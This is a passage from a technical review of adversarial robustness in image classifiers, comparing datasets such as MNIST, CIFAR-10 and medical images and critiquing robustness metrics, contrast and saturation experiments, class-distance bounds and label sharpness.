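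*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) counts only the perturbation sizes at which accuracy stays above a practical minimum. This is useful for deciding whether a system is fit for a particular job, but less useful for comparing results across datasets. With a minimum of 85%, for example, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% clean accuracy would get no credit at any perturbation size.

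The most developed alternative compares a model to others with the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on new photographs and on altered and attacked ones. They point out that clean accuracy "acts as a confounder". In one of their examples, one model falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher final accuracy but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

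To separate accuracy from robustness, they plot accuracy on the new test set against accuracy on the standard one for 78 ordinary models. With both axes in log-odds, the points lie close to a straight line. This line gives β(x), the accuracy one would expect on the new test set from a model with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

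ρ = (accuracy on the new test set) − β(accuracy on the standard test set)

Suppose ordinary models lose 0.5 in log-odds. We would then expect a model with 80% clean accuracy to fall to 70.8%, and one with 90% to fall to 84.5%. The first model in the example scores 4.2 points above its expected accuracy, and the second scores 8.5 points below. This method uses the data to estimate how much a model of a given accuracy should lose, so we don't have to choose between ratios and differences in advance.

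A model with a high ρ isn't necessarily useful, because a defence can raise ρ while lowering both clean and shifted accuracy. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. Yet ResNet50 models with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than those without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference, which they call relative robustness.

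Taori and colleagues' method works well for models that share a dataset, but it is hard to extend to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fitting a separate line to each dataset gives ordinary networks a ρ near zero on both by construction, which removes any difference between the datasets, whether real or an artefact. Fitting a single line to both would require MNIST networks with clean accuracies as low as 80%, perhaps trained on very few digits. Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet models trained on less data stayed on the same line, but they tested this with new photographs, not attacks, and the baseline may follow a different trend under attack.

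Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that a shared baseline can mislead when models have different training data. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs with the CIFAR-10 classes. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the reference, the ImageNet networks looked more robust, scoring 3.9 points higher than expected on average, but with ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the CIFAR-10 networks did. Each group looked more robust when the reference was a test it had not trained for, because its low score there lowered its expected score on CIFAR-10.2.

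Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting accuracy from both references at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. The ImageNet networks' advantage then shrinks to 0.6 points. But the method requires testing every network on both reference test sets, and it assumes that the two training datasets are fairly similar. Shi and colleagues could match some ImageNet classes to those of CIFAR-10, but no such match exists between digits and objects, so a network trained only to classify digits has no correct label for a photograph of a truck.

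## What happens when the images or the task are held fixed?

Switching from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes both the images and the task. Researchers can separate the effects of these changes by varying only the task or only the images.

### Digits and objects in the same images

Kunhardt and colleagues kept the images fixed with their Fusion dataset. They made each image by averaging an MNIST digit M and a CIFAR-10 photograph C, pixel by pixel:

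F = 0.5M + 0.5C

The result looks like a faded photograph with a faint digit over it. They shuffled both collections before every pass through the training data, so a digit was almost never paired with the same photograph twice and a network couldn't use the photograph to guess the digit. For each architecture, they trained 20 networks to classify the digit and 20 to classify the object. They attacked both groups with FGSM on the same test images and computed R, the average share of clean accuracy that a network keeps as ε goes from 0 to 0.3.

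| Architecture | R, naming the digit | R, naming the object | Ratio | Ratio of MNIST to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.255 | 0.087 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.296 | 0.084 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Fully connected | 0.150 | 0.023 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

The digit networks were more robust in all three architectures, even though both groups received the same kind of image and had a chance level of 10%. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the task plays "a critical role".

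But the design doesn't match the two tasks for discriminability. Before the attack, the digit networks were about as accurate as networks trained on plain MNIST (around 99% for ResNet50). The object networks must have started much lower, since ResNet50 peaked at around 80% on the original photographs and adding a digit is unlikely to make them easier to recognise. R corrects for the lower starting point, but not for images that lie closer to the decision boundary. The object scores are also very low. The fully connected networks scored 0.023, barely above the score of a network that gets every attacked image wrong.

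The two tasks also use different parts of the image: the photograph for object classification and the digit for digit classification. The part used for one task is noise for the other. The experiment is therefore a lot like comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 again, except that each image also contains irrelevant content from the other dataset.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, came closer to asking different questions about one picture. They trained a separate network of the same design for each of the 40 yes-or-no labels in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. They then tried to flip the networks' answers on the same 1,000 photographs, using changes small enough to leave each picture looking almost identical. They could flip the answer on most photographs for "big nose" and "young", but on none for "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace".

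This is weaker evidence than it seems that some questions are more robust than others. When a single network learned all 40 labels together, the attack worked for almost all of them, although the average error was nearly the same (9.06%, compared with 9.20% for the separate networks). The necklace network's resistance therefore came from that network, or from an attack that failed on it, and not from the question alone. The labels also have different baselines. Always giving the more common answer has an average error of only 19.96%, and it is hard to flip the answer of a network that heavily favours one.

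### Digits with and without a photograph behind them

In an appendix to the Fusion experiment, Kunhardt and colleagues compared the networks that named digits in Fusion images with those trained on plain MNIST. The task and chance level were the same, and clean accuracy was about the same at every stage of training examined, except for ResNet50 after one epoch. The accuracy curves can therefore be compared without normalization, and the Fusion curves fall faster. R on the Fusion images is 49% of its MNIST value for LeNet, 52% for ResNet50 and 48% for the fully connected network.

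Something about the images must explain this drop, because clean accuracy can't. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of the Fusion images. But blending also halved the digit's contrast when it put a photograph behind it. A white stroke differs from the black background by 1 in MNIST, but adds only 0.5 to the photograph in a Fusion image. The limits on the attack stayed the same, so every attack was twice as large relative to the digit's contrast.

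Suppose the digits were faded to half their pixel values, with no photograph behind them. A network could double every pixel value and then classify the digit as usual, so an attack of size ε on a faded digit would have the same effect as an attack of size 2ε on the original. R from 0 to 0.3 on the faded digits would therefore equal R from 0 to 0.6 on the originals. If accuracy on the originals had already dropped to zero by 0.3, fading would cut R exactly in half, and otherwise by less. The Fusion scores are all close to half the MNIST scores, so fading could account for most of the drop and the photographs for little of it.

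Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the effect of contrast by retraining a network on each of several datasets at half, normal and double contrast, then attacking it with FGSM, PGD and two other methods. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed, at 97.97%, 98.34% and 98.44%. But with no defence, the half-contrast network was about 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others under attack at ε = 2/255, and 33 points less accurate under FGSM at ε = 16/255.

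On CIFAR-100, robustness mostly rose with contrast, even though the half-contrast network had the highest clean accuracy (75.13%, compared with 74.57% at normal contrast and 72.15% at double). Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other features easier to recognise, but if that were the main reason, clean accuracy should have risen too. A simpler explanation is that raising the contrast increases the differences between images while ε stays the same. This doesn't explain why double contrast sometimes did worse than normal contrast at the largest ε. Doubling the contrast may destroy detail.

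They also varied the image size, and MNIST networks trained on 14 × 14 pixel digits resisted attacks better than those trained on larger versions, with one exception. Kunhardt and colleagues had enlarged MNIST to match CIFAR-10, and in their preliminary tests the enlarged three-channel version was slightly less robust than the original. The resizing therefore probably didn't create MNIST's advantage.

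A network's score depends much more on the last dataset it was trained on than on an earlier one. Kunhardt and colleagues trained networks on either MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then retrained them on the other. Starting with MNIST raised LeNet's final score on CIFAR-10 from 0.097 to 0.109 but lowered ResNet50's from 0.139 to 0.115. Starting with CIFAR-10 changed the final MNIST scores by less than 0.02 in every architecture.

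### Changing pixel values without changing labels

The contrast experiments change the images while keeping the task fixed. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) did this more systematically, and with adversarial training, in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They started by observing that MNIST images are nearly black and white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST's pixel values are near 0 and another 8% are near 1. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 are spread much more evenly.

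Ding and colleagues made MNIST greyer and CIFAR-10 more extreme, and kept all the labels. To make MNIST greyer they used smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours in a small square and then keeps the average or the original value, whichever is brighter. The strokes stay white but gain grey edges. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

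Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values away from 0.5, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. At level 8, for example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

For each version of each dataset, they trained one network normally to measure how hard the images are to classify. They trained another with PGD adversarial training and attacked it with PGD, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

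| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed to level 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed to level 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
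| CIFAR-10, saturated to level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturated to level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite saturation | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 8 made it slightly harder for ordinary networks but raised robust accuracy by 35 points. Smoothing MNIST to level 8 lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 12 points. Robustness can therefore change a lot even when the labels stay the same and the difficulty of the ordinary task hardly changes.

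Xiong and colleagues' summary that the networks kept their clean accuracy holds for ordinary training at moderate saturation, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost five points. This loss strengthens the result, because the networks with lower clean accuracy were more robust. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy would widen the gap, since the share of clean accuracy kept under attack rises from 51% on the original images to 97% at level 8.

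Network size doesn't explain the effect either. Ding and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a network a sixteenth as wide, and saturation to level 8 still raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 61.9%. On MNIST, a network four times as wide as the standard one reached 94.9% robust accuracy on the original digits but only 83.8% on the most heavily smoothed ones.

Ordinary photography can cause similar changes. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by gamma correction, raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Normally trained networks stayed about equally accurate, but the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A defence tested on photographs from one camera might therefore do noticeably better or worse on photographs of the same scenes from another.

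### Harder to classify but easier to defend

An easier dataset does not always make a network more robust. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, which replaced each picture with white outlines on black. The outlines contain less information, and ordinary networks classified them less accurately (88.3%, compared with 92.7% on the original pictures). But adversarially trained networks had 86.6% robust accuracy on the outlines and only 65.3% on the original pictures.

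However, which version is harder depends on the training. The adversarially trained networks also had higher clean accuracy on the outlines, at 87.2% compared with 81.2%, so the outlines were easier for them even before any attack. Saturated CIFAR-10 is a better counterexample because the networks adversarially trained on it were less accurate on unaltered images but still more robust.

Both results show that clean accuracy doesn't capture everything in the data that affects robustness. They are consistent with the bird experiments of Cui and colleagues, in which networks were easier to fool when the species were similar. Class similarity and pixel statistics can each affect robustness while the other is held roughly constant.

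### Room for the attack and distance between classes

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons why saturation helps. One is that it limits the perturbations an attack can use. A pixel value in the middle of the range can move up or down by ε, but a value of 0 can only go up and a value of 1 can only go down. This halves the allowed range for each saturated value, and the reductions multiply across the 3,072 values in an image. On average, the space of permitted perturbations is smaller by a factor of nearly 2^3,000 for fully saturated images than for the originals.

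One experiment tested this explanation by letting PGD push pixel values below 0 and above 1, which gives every image the same amount of room. If lack of room had protected the saturated images, their robust accuracy should have dropped sharply, but the extra room helped the attack very little. Robust accuracy stayed at 78.1% for saturation level 8 and went from 79.7% to 79.4% for infinite saturation. The largest change in any version was on black-and-white MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

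The other possible reason is that saturation moves the classes further apart. Ding and colleagues measured the L2 distance from each image to the nearest images of other classes, and averaged it over the images with the closest such neighbours. Across their versions of the datasets, a larger distance mostly went with higher robust accuracy. But they then shrank the original and black-and-white digits towards mid-grey until the distances matched those of smoothed MNIST. The robust accuracies still differed:

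| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, shrunk | Black-and-white MNIST, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Distance may still contribute, but it can't be the full explanation. Ding and colleagues leave the cause open.

Their figures point to a third explanation, that a network can undo an attack by rounding. The shrunk black-and-white digits in the bottom row of the table have only two pixel values, about 0.1 and 0.9. An attack of size 0.3 can't push either value past 0.5, so a network that rounds each pixel to the nearer value recovers the original digit exactly. Smoothed digits have grey edges, which the same attack can push to either side of 0.5.

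The same reasoning applies to saturated CIFAR-10. The original files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so none is exactly 0.5 when scaled to between 0 and 1. At level 8, even the two closest values, 127 and 128, end up 0.125 away from 0.5, four times as far as the attack can move them. A network that rounded every pixel would therefore be immune to the attack, but it would in effect be classifying the fully saturated images, on which ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy. From level 8 upwards, the robust accuracies are all between 78.1% and 79.9%. This suggests that adversarial training taught the networks to do something much like rounding, although nobody examined their internals to check.

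Rounding protects against an L∞ limit, but not against an attacker who may turn a few black pixels fully white. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the leading robust network of the time did little better than rounding under L∞ and was highly vulnerable under L2 and L0. Ding and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks, so the benefit of saturation might be much smaller under another norm.

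Rounding can also make a network ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple MNIST classifier that rounds its input and so resists L∞ attacks up to about ε = 0.5. The paper alters digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. After rounding, the altered images are identical to the originals, so the classifier confidently gives the old label, which robust accuracy counts as correct.

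### Backgrounds and newer tests

The Fusion experiment couldn't separate the effect of a background from that of lower contrast. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* changed only the background, giving MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. This had almost no effect on the accuracy of ordinary networks. But when an attack of size 0.5 caused errors in an adversarially trained network, they were mostly confusions between digits that shared a background.

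The same paper put a white background behind all 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set, without retraining the network. Clean accuracy on cats rose from 71.0% to 74.2%, while accuracy under a variant of PGD rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. The gain in clean accuracy is much too small to explain the gain under attack. However, only the cats got new backgrounds, so the gain under attack could also be explained by the network having learned to associate white backgrounds with cats. In that case, it might also mistake a dog on a white background for a cat.

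Nobody appears to have repeated the Fusion experiment with a stronger attack, which Kunhardt and colleagues left to future work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on whether simpler attacks give reliable rankings. It tested training methods and architectures with a combination of FGSM and PGD, then with AutoAttack, and reached the same conclusions in nearly all cases. But it didn't use FGSM alone, and it compared models instead of datasets. Ding and colleagues' results are more reliable because they used PGD both to train and to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites their result as "a critical finding".

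Changing one thing at a time remains useful for newer kinds of model. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that look up stored bit patterns instead of multiplying by weights, so they must first convert each MNIST image into bits. The paper varies the conversion rule and keeps the rest of the network fixed. It treats comparisons between whole architectures as only descriptive, because those also differ in memory and capacity.

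Ding and colleagues also warned that a defence might do well on one dataset and not on another. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives a recent example. It compares adversarial training by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards, with the usual supervised kind. On CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-learning version was well ahead under every attack in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its lead was smaller, and it fell slightly behind under one attack, with 17.95% accuracy to the supervised version's 19.02%. The paper suggests that the benefit depends on the network having enough capacity for the task. But it used the same training settings on every dataset, and tuning them separately might have restored the lead.

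## How much robustness do the data themselves allow?

A gap in robustness between two datasets can be an artefact of measurement. The attack may work better on one dataset, or the score may not account for how common each class is, and a better measurement would shrink the gap. But some data also limit how robust any classifier can be. If an attack can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, every classifier will get at least one of them wrong, however well it is trained or tested.

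### Two labellings of the same images

Ding and colleagues give an example in which clean accuracy does not reveal this limit. Each image has d pixel values, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Under one labelling, an image belongs to class 1 if its first pixel value is above ½; under the other, it does if its values sum to more than d/2. In both cases, a simple rule classifies every image correctly, so the Bayes error is zero.

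An L∞ attack of size ε defeats the first rule only when the first pixel value lies within ε of ½. This is true for a fraction 2ε of the images, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255.

The second rule does much worse, because an attack can move all d values in the same direction and shift their sum by dε. The rule survives only if the sum is further than that from d/2. If each value has variance v, the sum has variance dv. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number lands far from its mean, then puts the share of surviving images at v/(dε²) or less. Ding and colleagues use v = ¼, which gives

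robust error ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²)

A value spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the bound is true but loose. For 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, it gives an error of at least 91.7%, and using the correct variance raises this to 97.2%. The true error is higher still, because the sum has a standard deviation of 16 and the attack moves it by 96, leaving only about two images in a billion correctly classified.

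These figures describe the rule with the highest clean accuracy, which isn't necessarily the best rule under attack. A classifier that always predicts "class 1" is right half the time at every ε. At least 50% accuracy under attack is therefore possible with the second labelling, but a classifier with perfect clean accuracy must score far below that.

The Bayes error doesn't reflect any of this because it doesn't depend on distances. Any reversible change to the images leaves the Bayes error the same, since a classifier can undo the change first. But a reversible change can move the classes closer together or further apart, as moderate saturation did in CIFAR-10.

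Ding and colleagues also prove that, however such random images are divided into ten equally common classes, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy must fail on at least 94% of them under an L2 attack of size 0.5. By the same formula, it must fail on at least 79% under an attack of size 0.3.

Real images can be much less vulnerable than that. Ding and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits rounded to black and white, using a method that proves an upper limit on the error under any permitted attack. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy, and the limit was 3.00% for L∞ attacks up to 0.3, which include every L2 attack up to 0.3. On the original digits, the same method could only prove a limit of 37.70%.

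### The lowest possible error under attack

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show how to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can reach under attack on two equally common classes. They match images from one class with images from the other that the attack can make identical. Under L∞, these are images at most 2ε apart, since the attack can move each of them halfway. A classifier can get at most one image in each pair right. If m is the largest share of each class that one can match in this way, then

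lowest error under attack = m/2

Suppose each class has 100 images, and 30 from one class match 30 from the other. Every classifier then gets at least 30 of the 200 images (15%) wrong, and Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this minimum. In the first labelling above, m is 4ε, so the lowest error is 2ε and the simple rule is the best possible. If every image has a match, the lowest error is 50%, the same as guessing.

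*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives similar limits that depend on the geometry of the classes and apply to every classifier. Earlier proofs derived vulnerability from the errors a classifier already makes without an attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that networks trained to resist attack fell further short of it as ε grew. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, so much of the low robust accuracy there seems to come from the networks and their training.

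### Why the same ε is not the same test

A perturbation of a given size ε can do more damage when the classes are closer together. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, in samples of 10,000 images per dataset. The table shows the smallest distance in each dataset's sample.

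| Dataset | Smallest distance, L∞ | Smallest distance, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 |

An L∞ attack of size 0.07 can turn one traffic sign into a sign of another class, but 0.07 is only 8% of the smallest distance between images of different classes on MNIST. Risse and colleagues conclude that robustness at ε = 0.3 is reasonable to expect on MNIST but impossible on the traffic signs.

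Accuracy and robustness must conflict once ε reaches half the distance between two images, rather than the full distance they give. At half the distance, the attack can move both images to the midpoint, so errors become unavoidable. This happens at 0.44 for MNIST, 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the traffic signs. An attack of 8/255, or 0.031, is therefore small on MNIST but almost reaches the limit for the closest pair of traffic signs.

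The order of the datasets also depends on the norm. Under L2, the closest images of different classes are further apart in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, partly because CIFAR-10 images have four times as many pixel values. Enlarging the digits to 32 × 32 pixels and copying them into three colour channels, as Kunhardt and colleagues did, would roughly double MNIST's L2 distance and make it larger than CIFAR-10's again. The L∞ distance would probably change very little.

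The smallest distance in a dataset describes only one pair of images, so it is a poor guide to the dataset as a whole. Risse and colleagues found that smallest distances did not fully predict the relative robustness of networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the usual attacks are too small to make errors unavoidable. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class has perfect accuracy under any attack smaller than r, because the attacked image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

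The table shows the L∞ distances they measured between training images. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The classes are far enough apart not to overlap even under the stronger attack (ε = 0.3) that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, so overlap doesn't explain why their networks were so much less accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

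Kunhardt and colleagues used attacks of up to 0.3 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 this is well above half the smallest distance, so some errors were unavoidable. But their ResNet50 networks averaged only about 11% accuracy over the whole interval. If the networks had kept their 80% clean accuracy up to ε = 0.1 and then failed completely, they would have averaged about 27%. So they must have lost most of their accuracy at attack sizes where a perfect score was still possible.

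However, Yang and colleagues measured distances in a sample, while their theorem covers every image a class could contain. A larger sample usually contains a closer pair. The smallest distance for CIFAR-10 was 0.27 in the 10,000 images Risse and colleagues used but 0.21 in the full training set. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels. Including these images would have brought the smallest distance to zero in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

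The classifier in the proof also has to know every image in each class, while a network must learn from examples. So data can also limit robustness by making a robust classifier hard to learn, even when one exists. One CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained on attacked images classified about 93% of those training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. More data might help, since Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when they used all 50,000 training images, though on MNIST it stopped improving at about 27,000.

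### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski propose a measure of how close together two images can lie while having different labels. For images xⱼ and xₖ with labels yⱼ and yₖ, each 0 or 1, the label sharpness is

K = max over all pairs of |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

The numerator is 0 when the labels agree and 1 when they differ. K is therefore the reciprocal of the smallest L2 distance between images with different labels, which is the distance that Risse and colleagues report. In practice, Konz and Mazurowski calculate K from 1,000 images, half from each class.

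One study compared seven sets of radiology images with four sets of natural images (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST). Each set was turned into a task with two equally common classes, so chance accuracy was always 50%. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical images and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural ones. The higher value for medical images makes sense, because a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks healthy.

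These values make sense for pixel values from 0 to 255, but they are impossible on the 0–1 scale, to which the paper describes scaling the images. On that scale, two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels are at most 388 apart, so sharpness could not fall below 0.0026. The choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison, as long as it is the same for every dataset.

Konz and Mazurowski then trained six networks on each dataset, using 500 to 1,750 images, and attacked them with FGSM at sizes from 1/255 to 8/255. They measured how much each attack raised the loss and correlated this loss penalty with label sharpness. The correlation varied with the network and the attack size.

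| Datasets | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Seven medical | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Four natural | −0.66 | −0.24 |

Across all the datasets, higher sharpness went with a larger penalty, as predicted. Among the natural image datasets, higher sharpness went with a smaller penalty, though four datasets are too few to conclude much. The overall correlation seems to come largely from the difference between medical and natural images, which differ in many ways besides sharpness.

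Giving every task the same chance level did not make the tasks equally hard. With 1,000 training images, ResNet-18 had a loss of 0.53 on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 1.35 on unaltered chest X-rays. Assigning each class a probability of 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so the X-ray network was confident in many wrong answers before any attack. Subtracting the loss on unaltered images doesn't fully correct for this, because the loss has no upper limit and depends on confidence as well as the number of errors.

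### From real images to attacked ones

Konz and Mazurowski also offer a theorem linking label sharpness to robustness. They start from an earlier result that the smallest perturbation able to fool a network on a given image has a size of at least

margin / (√2 · K_f)

The margin is the gap between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. K_f is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as the image changes. K_f provably approaches the label sharpness K as the training set grows. Replacing K_f with K gives a guaranteed robustness proportional to 1/K.

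The problem is that K_f means something different in each step. The proof that it approaches K covers only changes from one real image to another. The paper assumes that these images lie on the data manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and a footnote excludes attacked images from this assumption. But the earlier result requires a K_f that holds in every direction, including those that lead off the surface, where attacks can go.

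For example, suppose images have two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in real images. A network computes x₁ + 100x₂. Between real images, its output changes no faster than x₁ does, but raising x₂ by 0.01 has the same effect as raising x₁ by 1. Label sharpness depends only on the real images and their labels, so it can't reveal this weakness.

Even without this gap, the theorem would give only a lower bound on robustness, so high sharpness would weaken the guarantee without proving that a network is easy to fool.

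The medical images also appear to be far enough apart for errors to be avoidable. If the published sharpness uses the 0–255 scale, the closest medical images with different labels are typically separated by an L2 distance of about 16 on the 0–1 scale. An L∞ attack of 4/255 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 6, which is less than half that separation.

### Medical images against photographs

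The claim that medical images are more vulnerable than photographs comes mainly from Ma and colleagues, who tested three two-class tasks. The table shows their results at ε = 1/255. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient's image a higher disease score than a random healthy patient's, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD |
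|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 81.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% | 61.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 78.7% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues contrast this with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where they say attacks often need perturbations larger than 8/255. But this figure comes from another paper and refers to targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong class. Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes an untargeted attack is much easier.

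Networks for photographs also fail under small perturbations when attacks are untargeted. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network for Restricted ImageNet fell from 93.5% to 7.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as the chest X-ray network's. Risse and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network that still had 40% accuracy at 1/255, but only 1% at 4/255. Photographs may be somewhat harder to attack, but these results don't support an eightfold difference.

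The scaling of pixel values, by contrast, could mean that the medical networks are more fragile than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. If they measured ε on that scale, their 1/255 equals only 0.5/255 on the usual one.

The chest X-ray network also had an AUC of only 61%, which means it could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, even though its clean accuracy was 94% against a chance level of 50%. Both figures make sense if most of the X-rays came from healthy patients and the network nearly always answered "no finding". In that case, its high clean accuracy is little evidence of how easy the images are to classify.

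Ma and colleagues also compared chest X-ray tasks with two, three and four classes. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3/255 was 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively, and they concluded that datasets with more classes are more vulnerable. But clean accuracy also fell, from 94.0% to 90.0% and 84.3%, and the chance level fell from 50% to 25%. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack still fell steeply, from 17% to 4%. Under another strong attack, though, the three-class network had the highest accuracy.

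Some medical images may be more vulnerable than others. The skin network did much better than the other two under FGSM, despite having the lowest clean accuracy. Konz and Mazurowski found that a set of skin photographs had a label sharpness of about 1 × 10⁻⁴, close to that of natural images. This fits the idea that images are easier to attack when they look alike. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on diagnosing malaria from microscope images, cites a similar explanation, that medical images are highly standardised and their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap.

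More recent experiments show that networks can learn to resist attacks on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five medical tasks and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Ordinary networks had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.04%, while adversarially trained ones had between 57% and 74%. Common classes don't inflate balanced accuracy, but the chance level is 11% on one of the tasks and 50% on another, so equal scores on those two wouldn't mean equal performance. The researchers also didn't train networks on photographs, so the results can't show whether medical images are more vulnerable than photographs.

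### Should a robustness score include discriminability?

Kunhardt and colleagues treat discriminability as a confound to remove. This is reasonable when the question is about a network, a training method or a kind of task. For example, extra wrong labels in one dataset would lower a network's scores on it without making the network easier to fool.

The alternative is to treat discriminability as a mediator, meaning one of the ways a dataset makes networks robust. Exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight, so a study that compared only people of equal weight would miss part of the benefit. Likewise, a comparison of how robust two datasets make networks would miss part of the difference if it removed the effect of discriminability.

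The two labellings of Ding and colleagues are a clear example of why a robustness score should keep differences that come from the data. The best rule for each labelling has 100% clean accuracy, but an attack of size 8/255 defeats one rule on 6% of images and the other on nearly all of them. A correction that made the two rules look equally robust would mislead anyone relying on the second.

Whether to adjust for how close the classes are therefore depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how easily someone could alter its scans should count the closeness of the classes, because an attacker can exploit it. A researcher who wants to know whether diagnosis is inherently fragile to learn needs to compare it with a task whose classes are about equally close.

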